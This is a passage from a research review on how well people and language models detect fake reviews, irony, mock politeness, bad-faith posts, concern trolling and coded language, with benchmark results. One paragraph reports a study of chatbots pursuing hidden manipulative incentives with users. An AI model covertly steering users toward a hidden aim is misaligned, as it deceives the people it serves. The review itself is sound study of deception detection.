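| All three | about 88% |

The comparison in the last row is designed much like the hotel collection, and its accuracy is close to the 89.8% that Ott and colleagues reported. Much of the hotel classifier's success may therefore have come from telling two groups of writers apart. The 60% to 70% accuracy in the first row better indicates how well a classifier can detect a false opinion from someone who knows the product.

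Even that may be optimistic for some products. The same paper describes an earlier study in which a classifier could distinguish honest reviews from ones made up by people who did not know the product, though not very well. It did no better than chance when the people lying knew the product.

In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2014), Li, Ott and colleagues asked 14 hotel employees, who know their product well, to write fake reviews. Each wrote ten glowing reviews of their own hotel and ten bad reviews of its biggest local competitor. The bad reviews are the closest match in these collections to a heater review from a rival shop, because the employees are real rivals pretending to be dissatisfied customers.

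A classifier separated the employees' fakes from customers' reviews with about 80% accuracy, but it also separated the employees' fakes from the paid workers' fakes with 76% accuracy. Some of that second result may reflect the employees' personal styles, since there were only 14 of them. The result still shows that a classifier can sort reviews by who wrote them without learning anything about honesty.

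The employees included the details of rooms and surroundings that the paid workers left out, so missing detail is a poor way to spot an insider's fake review. Li and colleagues suggest that exaggerated feeling and overuse of "I" may be more reliable signs. By that standard, the four uses of "I" in the heater review are a sign that it is fake.

The cues a classifier learns also depend on the subject of the reviews. One trained on the Chicago hotel reviews classified 79% of restaurant reviews correctly, but only 55% of doctor reviews. Even among hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" does little to help identify fakes about other cities, though those fakes tend to repeat the name of the hotel's city too.

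### Newer models on the same hotels

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, gave four language models all 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them complaints, without any examples labeled honest or fake. The table compares their results with those of the students and the 2011 classifier, although these were tested only on favorable reviews. The last column gives *d*′, which measures how well a judge separates honest texts from fakes, regardless of how readily the judge calls a text fake.

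| Judge | Honest reviews right | Fakes right | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 87.5% | 36.3% | 61.9% | 0.8 |
| Student 2 | 95.0% | 18.8% | 56.9% | 0.8 |
| Student 3 | 70.0% | 36.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 |
| Trained classifier (2011) | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.1% | 36.1% | 65.1% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.4% | 48.4% | 66.9% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.5% | 36.3% | 63.9% | 1.0 |
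| Nova Pro | 90.9% | 19.4% | 55.1% | 0.5 |

Qu and colleagues' claim that the models did no better than random guessing is misleading, because it rests on an average F1 score of 0.48 for fakes. A model that rarely calls a review fake will have a low F1 score even if it is usually right when it does, and 86% of the reviews GPT-5 mini called fake were fake. Three of the models separated genuine and fake reviews about as well as o3 and GPT-4.1 did, but they missed most fakes partly because they were too inclined to call reviews genuine.

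The researchers then gave the models the words that were most predictive in a simple classifier and asked what writing habits might explain them. One answer was that fake reviewers repeat the names of hotels and cities. With these explanations in the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by two to five points. Nova Pro's *d*′ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, but *d*′ hardly changed for the other three models, so the explanations mainly made those three more likely to call a review fake.

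Claude Haiku 4.5 judged reviews less accurately when asked to list signs of a fake review from general knowledge and then use that list. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.9%, and *d*′ fell from 1.0 to 0.5. A list based on 60 sample reviews also lowered its accuracy, to 62.7%. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that asking a model to apply its general knowledge about deception can make it a worse judge.

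Current frontier models might do better, but a limited search in December 2026 found no separate results for them on fake reviews. Markowitz and Levine's experiment included models newer than these four, but its hotel results combine them with older models.

### Reviews in other languages

Most of this evidence is in English. In *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025) tested small open-weight models on texts in English, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Romanian. The Spanish texts came from Spain and Mexico, for a total of six cultures. Only the English and Dutch collections contain reviews. The others contain opinions on disputed topics such as abortion and, in some cases, descriptions of friends, so the study provides little evidence about whether fake reviews differ between cultures.

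Models with further training on English examples of honest and deceptive text did best. Their advantage was large on the English collections and the Dutch product reviews, which suggests that some of what they learned in English carried over to Dutch. It was smaller on the Spanish, Italian and Romanian texts, but those differ from the Dutch reviews in subject as well as language. Showing one honest and one deceptive example to a model without the further training barely helped.

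On one English collection of hotel and electronics reviews, all the models were less accurate than a rule that calls every review deceptive. About 70% of the reviews are deceptive, some written by people lying about things they knew and others by people inventing an experience.

Papantoniou and colleagues also asked two of the better models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which features of the wording had led to their answers. Both models' explanations often included pronouns and emotion, but neither model used such features effectively to tell honest texts from deceptive ones. Llama's explanations sometimes included features that were not on the list the researchers provided.

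### Yelp's filter

Researchers can study reviews that a website has removed as suspicious instead of paying people to write fakes. These reviews come from people with real motives, and far more of them are available. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, collected about 64,000 reviews of Chicago-area hotels and restaurants from Yelp, which made its filtered reviews public. Yelp's software had filtered about 14% of the reviews collected.

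Wording was much less revealing in these reviews than in the hotel collection. Classifiers using the method of Ott and colleagues reached at most about 68% accuracy on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. Those trained on the paid workers' fakes scored only 53% to 55% on Yelp's hotel reviews. Word frequencies differed about twice as much between the paid fakes and honest reviews as between Yelp's filtered and unfiltered reviews.

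The reviewers' behavior told the researchers more. They measured five habits:

- the most reviews a person had posted in one day
- the share of their reviews that were positive
- the average length of their reviews
- how far their ratings differed from other people's
- how closely their reviews resembled one another

Three-quarters of the people whose reviews Yelp filtered had posted at least six reviews in one day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three. Reviewers' habits alone, including how often they posted and how long their reviews were, predicted Yelp's decisions with about 83% accuracy. Adding the wording of the reviews raised accuracy only to about 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants. An LLM judge that reads a single review can't observe these habits, though the review's length hints at how long the person's reviews usually are.

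However, these figures measure how well the habits predict Yelp's decisions, which may differ from how well they predict lying. Yelp keeps its method secret. If its software removes reviews because an account posts too many in one day, the number of posts will predict the removals whether or not the writers lied.

Mukherjee and colleagues left out friend counts and votes for useful reviews, because filtering a review makes it less likely to attract either. But Yelp could have been using the five habits themselves, or something closely related to them. The researchers consider the filter fairly reliable partly because the reviewers it caught behaved abnormally, but the same pattern would appear if the filter simply penalized unusual behavior.

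Yelp acknowledges that its filter removes some honest reviews, and McGee notes in *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* that the filter also misses some fakes. A classifier trained on the filter's decisions learns both kinds of mistake.

The title of McGee's article points to a problem for complaints. A customer whose heater caught fire might open an account just to post one furious review, so the review would be both extreme and from a new account. A rival who posts a fake complaint from an old account with a varied history might look more trustworthy. In a dataset based on the filter's decisions, the customer's review could be labeled "fake" and the rival's "honest".

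### Spotting a machine or spotting a lie

Chatbots have made fake reviews cheap to produce, and many newer studies test whether people or models can recognize machine-written ones. Recognizing machine-written text is a different task from recognizing that a reviewer is lying, as the table shows.

| | Real experience | Invented experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | An ordinary honest review | The paid workers' hotel reviews |
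| **A chatbot wrote it** | A customer asks a chatbot to tidy up a real complaint | A seller asks a chatbot for praise from an imaginary buyer |

A perfect detector of machine writing would flag the real complaint that the customer wrote with a chatbot's help, and miss the heater review that the rival typed by hand. To test whether a judge can recognize an invented experience in machine-written text, researchers would have to compare the two reviews in the bottom row, both of which a chatbot wrote.

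*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 human-written Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products with 25 invented by ChatGPT o1, so the two sets differed both in who wrote them and in whether the writer had experience with the product. The researchers first studied how real customers write, then told the model to vary the length, use a casual tone and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

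In the first of three studies, 288 people in the UK judged all 50 reviews. They had to imagine working in quality assurance at Amazon and flagging suspicious reviews, but the instructions defined "fake" as AI-generated and "real" as human-written. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100. People who were more confident or more familiar with language models were no more accurate, but younger people did slightly better.

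The second study gave the same task to seven models, three times each. In this table, each model's accuracy is the average of the two columns before it. The paper's accuracy figures differ from these for several models, most of all Gemma 3 (35.6%).

| Judge | Human-written right | Machine-written right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% | 50.8% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
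| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

The models were no more accurate overall than people, and sometimes less, but most of them made different mistakes. People missed about two-thirds of the machine-written reviews and mistook about one-third of the human-written ones for machine-written. Most models labeled hardly any reviews as machine-written. Grok-3 labeled every review human-written, and ChatGPT o1 recognized its own writing in only one of 75 judgments. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. It scored so far below chance that it seems to have rated the machine-written reviews as more human than the real ones, although 50 reviews are too few to be sure.

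The paper's subtitle describes fake reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines", which is too broad because the experiment used only models from early 2025, with one prompt and no training for the task. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a specially trained model detected machine-written reviews well even though people struggled. Such detectors can fail on text from models they weren't trained on. More importantly, even a successful detector would not show whether the reviewer had used the product.

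### Why fake complaints pass

In the third study, Meng and colleagues looked for features of the reviews that correlated with whether they were judged correctly. For human judges, star rating had the strongest correlation. The higher the rating of a human-written review, the fewer people judged it correctly (a correlation of −.72). For machine-written reviews, the relationship was reversed (.75). Both results make sense if people tended to call reviews with high ratings fake and those with low ratings real, regardless of who or what wrote them.

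The models relied more on length. They did better on longer human-written reviews (.85) and worse on longer machine-written ones (−.47), so they seem to have treated length as a sign of a human writer. A dishonest seller could exploit this by asking a chatbot for more detail.

Distrusting praise is reasonable to some extent. The paper cites a 2023 UK government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake, most of them positive. But a reader who expects fake reviews to be positive will be less suspicious of a complaint, so feigned indignation is more likely to fool them. The heater review contains no praise for the shop and doesn't promote anything for the reader to buy.

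The evidence for this advantage is weak. The machine-written reviews averaged 3.9 stars, so at most nine of the 25 can have had one or two stars. People who accepted those reviews decided only that a human had written them, and might still have suspected a grudge if asked. In the hotel collections, people were slightly better at judging complaints than praise, although few people took part and paid humans had written the fakes.

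At least one model also seems to associate lying with praise. When Papantoniou and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to write honest and deceptive texts, it generally put more anger and sadness into the honest ones and more positive language into the deceptive ones. It also exaggerated the differences between them, often in several features of the wording, while in most of the human-written collections no feature differed even moderately. A judge that used Gemma's deceptive texts as a guide would look for gushing praise, and an angry complaint about dangerous heaters would seem honest.

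## Irony and mock politeness

Tests of irony describe an event and then give someone's comment on it. This makes them easier in one respect than judging a hotel review, where a model can't check whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The tests show whether a model can use known facts to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, use a story about two singers, Amy and Cathy, who perform together in an opera. They often sing off-key, and some of the audience whisper and chuckle. Afterwards Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." A reader can work out what Amy means in four steps:

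1. Literally, the sentence means that the performance was excellent.
2. That clashes with the situation, since the singing was poor and people laughed.
3. Amy was on stage, so she presumably knows it went badly. Cathy knows too, so Amy can't expect Cathy to believe her.
4. Amy is therefore joking, and her message is that they sang badly.

The third step separates irony from lying. In another version of the story, Amy says the same sentence to a director who may dismiss singers for mistakes. Her words still contradict the facts, but now she wants the listener to believe them.

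Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, turn the interpretation of irony into a calculation. Their imaginary listener interprets a remark both literally and ironically, then weights each interpretation by how likely it is in the situation:

P(message) = P(message if literal) × P(literal) + P(message if ironic) × P(ironic)

Suppose a reader who knows about the bad singing thinks there is a 90% chance that Amy is being ironic. She certainly means that the show went badly if she is being ironic, and certainly doesn't if she is being literal, so the probability that she means this is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 90%. After a good performance, the chance of irony might be only 2%, and the same words would almost certainly be praise.

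This formula finds the message a speaker wants to convey, so it can't detect lies. When Amy lies to the director, she wants to convey the literal message, just as she would if she were honest.

### Ten models and 300 people

Guo and colleagues wrote 14 versions of each of ten stories, varying how badly things went, what the listener knew and small details such as quotation marks around "superb". They then asked 300 people and ten models five questions about the stories, in Chinese. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers counted DeepSeek-V3.1 as two models, one with reasoning and one without. The table shows how often each group was right.

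| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker believe that things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models did better than people on every question except the one about irony. They recognized about 99% of the ironic remarks, compared with 87% for people, but they also called 67% to 78% of the other remarks ironic, compared with 38% for people. Their *d*′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of remark apart, was between 1.6 and 2.1, compared with 1.4 for people, so the models lost accuracy because they were too ready to call a remark ironic. It is less certain that they were better than people at telling the remarks apart, because each model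 missed at most one of the 80 ironic remarks, and a single extra miss can lower *d*′ by about 0.25.

Most of the false alarms seem to have been lies that the models mistook for irony. The published counts fit an answer key with 60 remarks that were not ironic, of which 20 were made after things went well and 40 were misleading remarks to someone who apparently didn't know that things had gone badly. The 67% false-alarm rate equals 40 of those 60 remarks. The models gave low irony ratings to praise after a clear success, so they probably called nearly all of the 40 misleading remarks ironic.

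One version of the opera story adds that Amy doesn't want the director to blame her, which makes it explicit that she is lying. The models' average estimate of the chance that Amy wanted the listener to think the show went well rose from 0.14 in the original story to 0.91, a bigger change than people's (0.25 to 0.75). Someone who wants the listener to believe a false statement is not being ironic, so the irony ratings should have dropped too. People's ratings dropped by 2.21 on the scale of the paper's statistical model, but the models' dropped by only 0.83. Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling", meaning that the models correctly inferred the speaker's intent but barely used it when judging irony. They suggest that the models treat almost any clash between a remark and the situation as irony.

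The models also gave high irony ratings to mild clashes. People's average irony rating rose gradually from 0.09 to 0.85 as the performance got worse over five levels. The models' rating had already reached 0.93 at the middle level, where Amy sang well and Cathy went off-key in one solo. At that level, Amy could simply be trying to be kind to Cathy.

The prompt may have caused some of the decoupling. It instructed the models to make their irony rating consistent with their ratings of belief and intent if the speaker's words differed from the speaker's true attitude. This could easily lead a model to treat any such difference as a sign of irony, although lies involve one too. The paper describes no similar instruction to the human participants.

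Guo and colleagues also conclude that the models lack second-order theory of mind, the ability to work out what one person thinks another person believes. Their own results make this doubtful, because the models scored eight points higher than people on the question about the speaker's expectations, which they included to test that ability.

The results are fairly encouraging for detecting performed sincerity, since the models nearly always recognized that Amy didn't believe what she said, even when they mislabeled her statement. These labeling errors could still matter in moderation, because a model that confuses lies with irony may be too quick to accept "I was only joking" as an excuse.

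### Polite words with a hostile purpose

Mock politeness resembles disguised adversarial framing more than most irony does, because the speaker attacks someone in words that sound kind. In a Chinese historical drama, one of the Emperor's consorts congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation hints that the child isn't his. The Empress understands the insult, but a less perceptive consort takes it as praise. The speaker wants some listeners to notice the hostility but can deny it if anyone objects.

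Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, asked six models to classify 100 Chinese conversations as polite, impolite or mock-polite. About 60 were authentic, from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated. They tried four prompts: basic instructions alone, and the same instructions with one example of each category, with definitions, or with both.

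| Model | Basic | Examples | Definitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86% | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen-Max | 72% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 78% | 87% | 78% | 87% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 86% | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| Kimi K2 | 82% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Average | 80.8% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 85.8% |

Examples alone didn't help on average, and they lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11 points. Definitions alone added about two points, and the two together added five. These gains are small, since each point is a single conversation. The definitions may have clarified the labels more than they improved the models' ability to recognize mock politeness. They describe mock politeness as a type of impoliteness, so without them a model could reasonably label a mock-polite remark impolite.

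Zhang and colleagues examined the mistakes of only one model, Kimi K2. When the prompt contained basic instructions or examples, Kimi mistook mock politeness for real politeness in 8% to 10% of cases. These percentages appear to be shares of all 100 conversations, which would make this mistake about half of Kimi's errors with those prompts. The mistake was less common when the prompt included definitions. Kimi recognized open rudeness reliably with every prompt.

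*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much larger test of newer models, with 1,592 questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, the drama with the pregnant rival. The answers come from 47 hours of commentary by an analyst who explains the dialogue line by line. An independent podcast or the original novel supports the analyst's interpretation for about two-thirds of the questions.

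GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall of the 34 models tested, at 73.5%. It did best at classifying remarks as polite, mock-polite or openly rude (89.6%), and scored 73.2% at choosing the speaker's real intention from four options. When it had to describe in its own words how each listener would react, another language model graded its answers at 58.4%. Recognizing that a remark is hostile therefore seems easier than explaining what the insult is and who will notice it.

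Some models may have remembered the drama instead of interpreting the dialogue. Changing the characters' names in 508 of the questions lowered Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy from 67.9% to 58.2%. Gemma 4 31B answered 62.0% of one set of questions correctly without the surrounding scene and 65.7% with it. That difference is surprisingly small if the scene contains the evidence needed to understand the remark.

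Adding a definition, which had helped in the smaller benchmark, lowered the scores of all three models that Kang and colleagues tried it on, by 4.6 to 15.8 points. One possible reason is that only about a fifth of the larger benchmark's questions asked for a label. The rest asked what the speaker meant or what a listener thought, which a definition of mock politeness doesn't help answer. This definition may also have led the models to interpret too many remarks as attacks, because it described the real intent as attacking or manipulating.

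Gemma's score rose from 65.7% to 85.2% when it was given an excerpt from the analyst's commentary on the remark. But the commentary explains what the speaker meant, so the increase mainly shows that Gemma can use a supplied explanation.

### Judging a remark and producing one

Models can sometimes recognize an appropriate reply without being able to write one. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared these two abilities in 14 models. They did not test irony. Instead, they used three other tasks:

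- rejecting a false assumption, such as the one in "How old is the current king of France?"
- choosing a word that fits what everyone knows, such as "the sun" instead of "a sun"
- completing a logical conclusion

Many models were better judges than writers, especially smaller open-weight models. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral 7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers, but it was over 30% accurate at judging whether an answer had rejected the assumption. On the word-choice task, Qwen3 14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge than as a writer.

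The comparison sometimes favored judging, however. Models were shown the false assumption in a question when judging answers, but had to notice it themselves when writing them. On the logic task, a model could judge half the answers correctly by guessing "true" or "false", but had to supply a suitable color when writing. The advantage also disappeared or reversed in some stronger models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging whether a sentence used the right one. Still, writing ability is a poor guide to judging ability.

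### Linking a statement to a belief

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences are absurd to say even though they could be true, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." They are absurd because a statement expresses its speaker's belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on examples of this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, in *Assertion and Belief*.

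The models mostly recognized that sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" are odd. They also recognized that the oddness depends on the speaker making a claim. In one version, a pupil called Robin has to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so the example makes sense because Robin is only reading the first part aloud. This setting raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence.

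However, the models don't seem to have reached these judgments by thinking about what Robin believed. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't stop feeling that it will break. Many of the models indicated that someone in this position would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when asked who might say such a sentence, they treated a person in this position as a real possibility. In their written reasoning, they often named Moore's paradox or stated the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and most of the models were fairly small.

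Knowing the rule is of limited use in detecting lies, because a liar makes a claim without admitting, as the speaker in Moore's example does, to not believing it.

### Clues left on purpose

Irony is overt, and some writers label it. Many Reddit users end sarcastic posts with "/s", and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a sarcasm test drawn from a collection that used this marker to find examples. A customer whose heater caught fire might write, "Wonderful heaters. Ours warmed the whole street, and then the fire brigade." Readers can tell that this is a complaint without investigating the customer, whereas the rival who writes "I have nothing against the owners" tries to hide the hostility.

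The same words can be a joke or a lie, depending on facts outside them. *Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism* describes a psychological test that uses a story in which one person sees another secretly break a rule, for example by stealing food. The culprit then says something false about it to the witness. The remark is a joke if the culprit knows that the witness saw everything, and a lie if not. Readers of the story are told what the culprit knows, but readers of a review rarely have that kind of information about its writer.

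Models also seem to rely on explicit contradictions. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of whether models understand white lies, found that they were good at catching lies that contradicted something explicit but struggled to infer deception from a person's motives. In the heater review, nothing in the text contradicts the writer's claims, and the main task is to discover the motive. If the prompt added that the reviewer worked for a rival shop, a current model would probably treat "I have nothing against the owners" as suspect. That would show that it could use the fact, but not that it could detect the performance without it.

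## Bad faith and disguised hostility in content moderation

Moderators seldom know facts about a writer, such as where they work, that could help show whether "I have nothing against the owners" is sincere. In most research on moderation, people therefore judge from a post alone whether its writer is hostile or insincere, and researchers then check whether a model gives the same answer.

*In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-4 to judge whether replies on X, formerly Twitter, were in good faith. The replies were to 2024 posts that had at least 100 comments and came from large news organizations or US government accounts. Two people independently labeled 397 of the replies as good or bad faith, and a third settled disagreements. ChatGPT-4 then read each post and reply with a list of criteria and answered yes or no to whether the reply was in good faith.

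| | People: good faith | People: bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT: good faith** | 103 | 19 |
| **ChatGPT: bad faith** | 23 | 252 |

ChatGPT matched the human label on 355 replies, or 89%. A rule that called every reply bad faith would have matched 68%, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

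Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their overall share of "bad faith" labels but assigned them at random. Here it is 57%, so κ = (0.894 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570), or 0.75. The two human coders agreed with each other on 87.7% of replies, with a κ of 0.64.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performs as well as a human coder, but ChatGPT's κ measures its agreement with the final label, while the coders' κ measures their agreement with each other. When the coders disagreed, the third person's vote settled the label in favor of one of them, so on average each coder matched the final label about 94% of the time. Measuring agreement with the final label favors the coders, because their votes helped decide it.

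The researchers then had ChatGPT label all 31,283 unique replies they had collected. It called 81.3% of replies from verified accounts bad faith, compared with 71.5% of replies from other accounts. (The paper's abstract gives 91.7% for verified accounts, which conflicts with its results.)

### Rude or insincere?

The prompt's criteria mostly describe a reply's tone and the quality of its argument. A sarcastic, dismissive, aggressive or derogatory tone counts as bad faith, as do personal attacks, changes of subject and speculative accusations. A respectful, positive or playful tone counts as good faith.

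One of the paper's examples of bad faith is a reply to NASA's broadcast of a crewed launch. It mocks the astronauts' age and suggests sending a nurse along. Another answers a bank chief's warning about political risks with a sarcastic list that includes illegal immigration and rigged elections. Both replies are hostile, but neither writer seems to be pretending anything, and the second may believe every word. If bad faith means pretending to want to learn, warn or help, these are poor examples of it.

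The paper's own definition comes closer to that meaning, since it includes "deliberate misrepresentation of facts". The prompt leaves out "deliberate" and mentions only misinformation or misrepresentation, so someone who sincerely repeats a false rumor also meets the criterion. The stricter version would be hard to apply, because a single reply rarely shows whether a falsehood was deliberate.

The 89% figure is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT can recognize open hostility and derailment about as people do, which is useful to a site that wants civil discussions. It is very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT can recognize performed sincerity, because a polite but insincere reply that fooled both the coders and ChatGPT would be among the 103 replies in the top left of the table and count as a success.

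This problem is older than LLM judges. The paper on *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language-understanding tests, includes instructions for people labeling Quora questions. The instructions define an insincere question as one meant to make a statement rather than get helpful answers. But the signs they list include a non-neutral tone, disparaging language and false information, so labelers could easily mark an angry person's question as insincere even if that person wants an answer.

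Models can also react to wording that has little to do with hostility. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that they flag comments partly for addressing somebody as "you". Rewriting toxic comments to avoid the word lowered the share that Claude Haiku flagged from 74.0% to 65.1%. The heater review calls the owners "they" throughout, so such a model might be a little less likely to flag it than the same accusation addressed to the owners.

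### Concern trolls

A concern troll pretends to share a group's aims and raises "concerns" that undermine them. Suppose the heater shop has an online group for its customers, and someone from the rival shop posts this:

> I love this place and I want it to do well, which is why I'm asking. Has anyone checked whether those heaters are safe around children? I'd hate to see the owners get into trouble.

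The post looks like good faith by the criteria in Chen and colleagues' prompt because it is relevant and respectful, asks a question and invites discussion. The hint that the heaters are dangerous might count as a speculative accusation, but a worried parent could have written the same words. A coder or model that labeled the post good faith would be applying the criteria correctly.

People who use the term "concern trolling" don't always mean that the concern is faked. The Swaddle's *What Is Concern Trolling* gives the example of someone who accepts that India's quotas for disadvantaged groups are about equal representation, but worries that a doctor who hasn't worked hard enough might be unsafe. It says people sometimes do this unconsciously. Such a person may be prejudiced and still sincerely worried, so a dataset labeled this way would mix sincere writers with writers who are pretending.

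Direct evidence of what trolls want is scarce. In *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, Hardaker (2010) searched a 172-million-word collection of online discussions for talk about trolling and found only one person who admitted to it, and that admission may have been an excuse for breaking the group's rules. The other examples were mostly accusations and denials. One accused poster replied, "I am not a troll", and claimed to be following a vet's advice, but a sincere horse owner and a troll would both say this. Hardaker points out that nobody can prove their sincerity, so a denial is unlikely to settle the matter.

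Some of those discussions took place in a group about horses. In *Conversational Goals and Internet Trolls*, Ellefson describes a poster there who asked for help because a dealer had supplied an untrained six-month-old horse for a small child to ride. Other members decided the poster was a troll, but Ellefson notes that the person may simply have been naive.

Ellefson defines a troll as someone who has aims that the other participants don't share and often can't see, and who achieves them by disrupting what the others are trying to do. By this definition, a single post may contain no evidence of trolling.

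Evidence of a poster's intent may exist outside the post itself. In the 1990s, a member of a newsgroup devoted to bad taste asked a cat lovers' newsgroup for advice about some fictional cats. The poster then told the bad-taste group about the plan, and others joined in with offensive advice. The cats' names, which were slang for genitals, were a clue to the poster's intent, but the announcement is much stronger evidence. Researchers could use announcements like this as ground truth, although their data would include only trolls who plan in public.

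Researchers can also get firm labels by assigning the hidden purpose themselves. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied conversations between people and chatbots, in which some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive. Two trained annotators rated a sample of the conversations on a five-point scale for how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. The average was 4.54 for the manipulative chatbots and 1.42 for the others. Ratings by an LLM judge also differed in the expected direction.

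This suggests that a whole conversation can reveal a hidden purpose that one message might not. However, the annotators agreed on the manipulation rating in only 35% of the 17 conversations they both read, and on the chatbot's tactic in 55% of 98 turns. Annotators looking for a hidden incentive also have an easier task than a moderator, who has no particular reason to suspect one.

The labels in *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogue, are less useful for this purpose because nobody independently established what the speakers intended. The study's four researchers judged which dialogues were manipulative, partly with the help of language models, and tried to keep only those on which most of them agreed.

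### Coded language

Concern trolls hide their purpose behind words that everyone understands, while other writers hide what their words mean. A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most people but has a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. Euphemisms and code words can also get a message past a moderator. For example, some people write "161" for "Anti-Fascist Action", because A and F are the first and sixth letters of the alphabet.

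Models can explain some coded phrases. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes a 2023 test that used a glossary of 300 dog whistles. A language model explained their hidden meanings better when the prompt defined the term "dog whistle". But people can replace a phrase once moderators learn it, so a model also needs to recognize coded phrases it hasn't seen before.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how coded language works instead of listing codes. Its taxonomy has 11 types of encoding, such as respelling a word, replacing it with a similar-sounding one or using emoji. The researchers tested the taxonomy on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Two trained annotators had found coded language in 44.8% of these, a high share partly because the researchers had searched for likely code words.

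Three models judged the posts with and without the taxonomy in the prompt. The paper reports accuracy and average recall, which are enough to calculate how many coded posts each model caught and how many ordinary posts it wrongly flagged. The last column gives *d*′, which measures how well a judge separates coded posts from ordinary ones. Each cell shows the result without the taxonomy, then with it.

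| Model | Accuracy | Coded posts caught | Ordinary posts flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 60% → 77% | 7% → 10% | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 72% → 80% | 9% → 14% | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 67% → 73% | 10% → 9% | 1.7 → 1.9 |

With a newer taxonomy, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 became somewhat better at recognizing coded language. Sonnet 4.6 also caught more of it, but mainly because it flagged more posts both with and without coded language. Older taxonomies helped less, and two of the four tested made GPT-5.4 less accurate than having none. A partial list may lead a model to overlook whatever the list omits.

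The new taxonomy helped more on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, raising accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The best model for Chinese reviews depends on whether missed reviews or false flags matter more. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, but a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right more often when it flagged one.

Coded language isn't a reliable sign of bad faith. Diners who write "newspaper eat" to mean "not tasty" are disguising a sincere opinion, which is almost the reverse of performed sincerity. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their taxonomy and warn against using the taxonomy to remove posts automatically, because vulnerable people also use code to discuss sensitive subjects. A model that decodes a post correctly still has to classify the message as hostile or not.

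Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that the more heavily people disguise their words to avoid automated moderation, the fewer readers can understand them. Someone who wants a large audience can therefore disguise only so much. Concern trolls don't face this limit, because they want everyone to understand their words and readers can do so without knowing their purpose.

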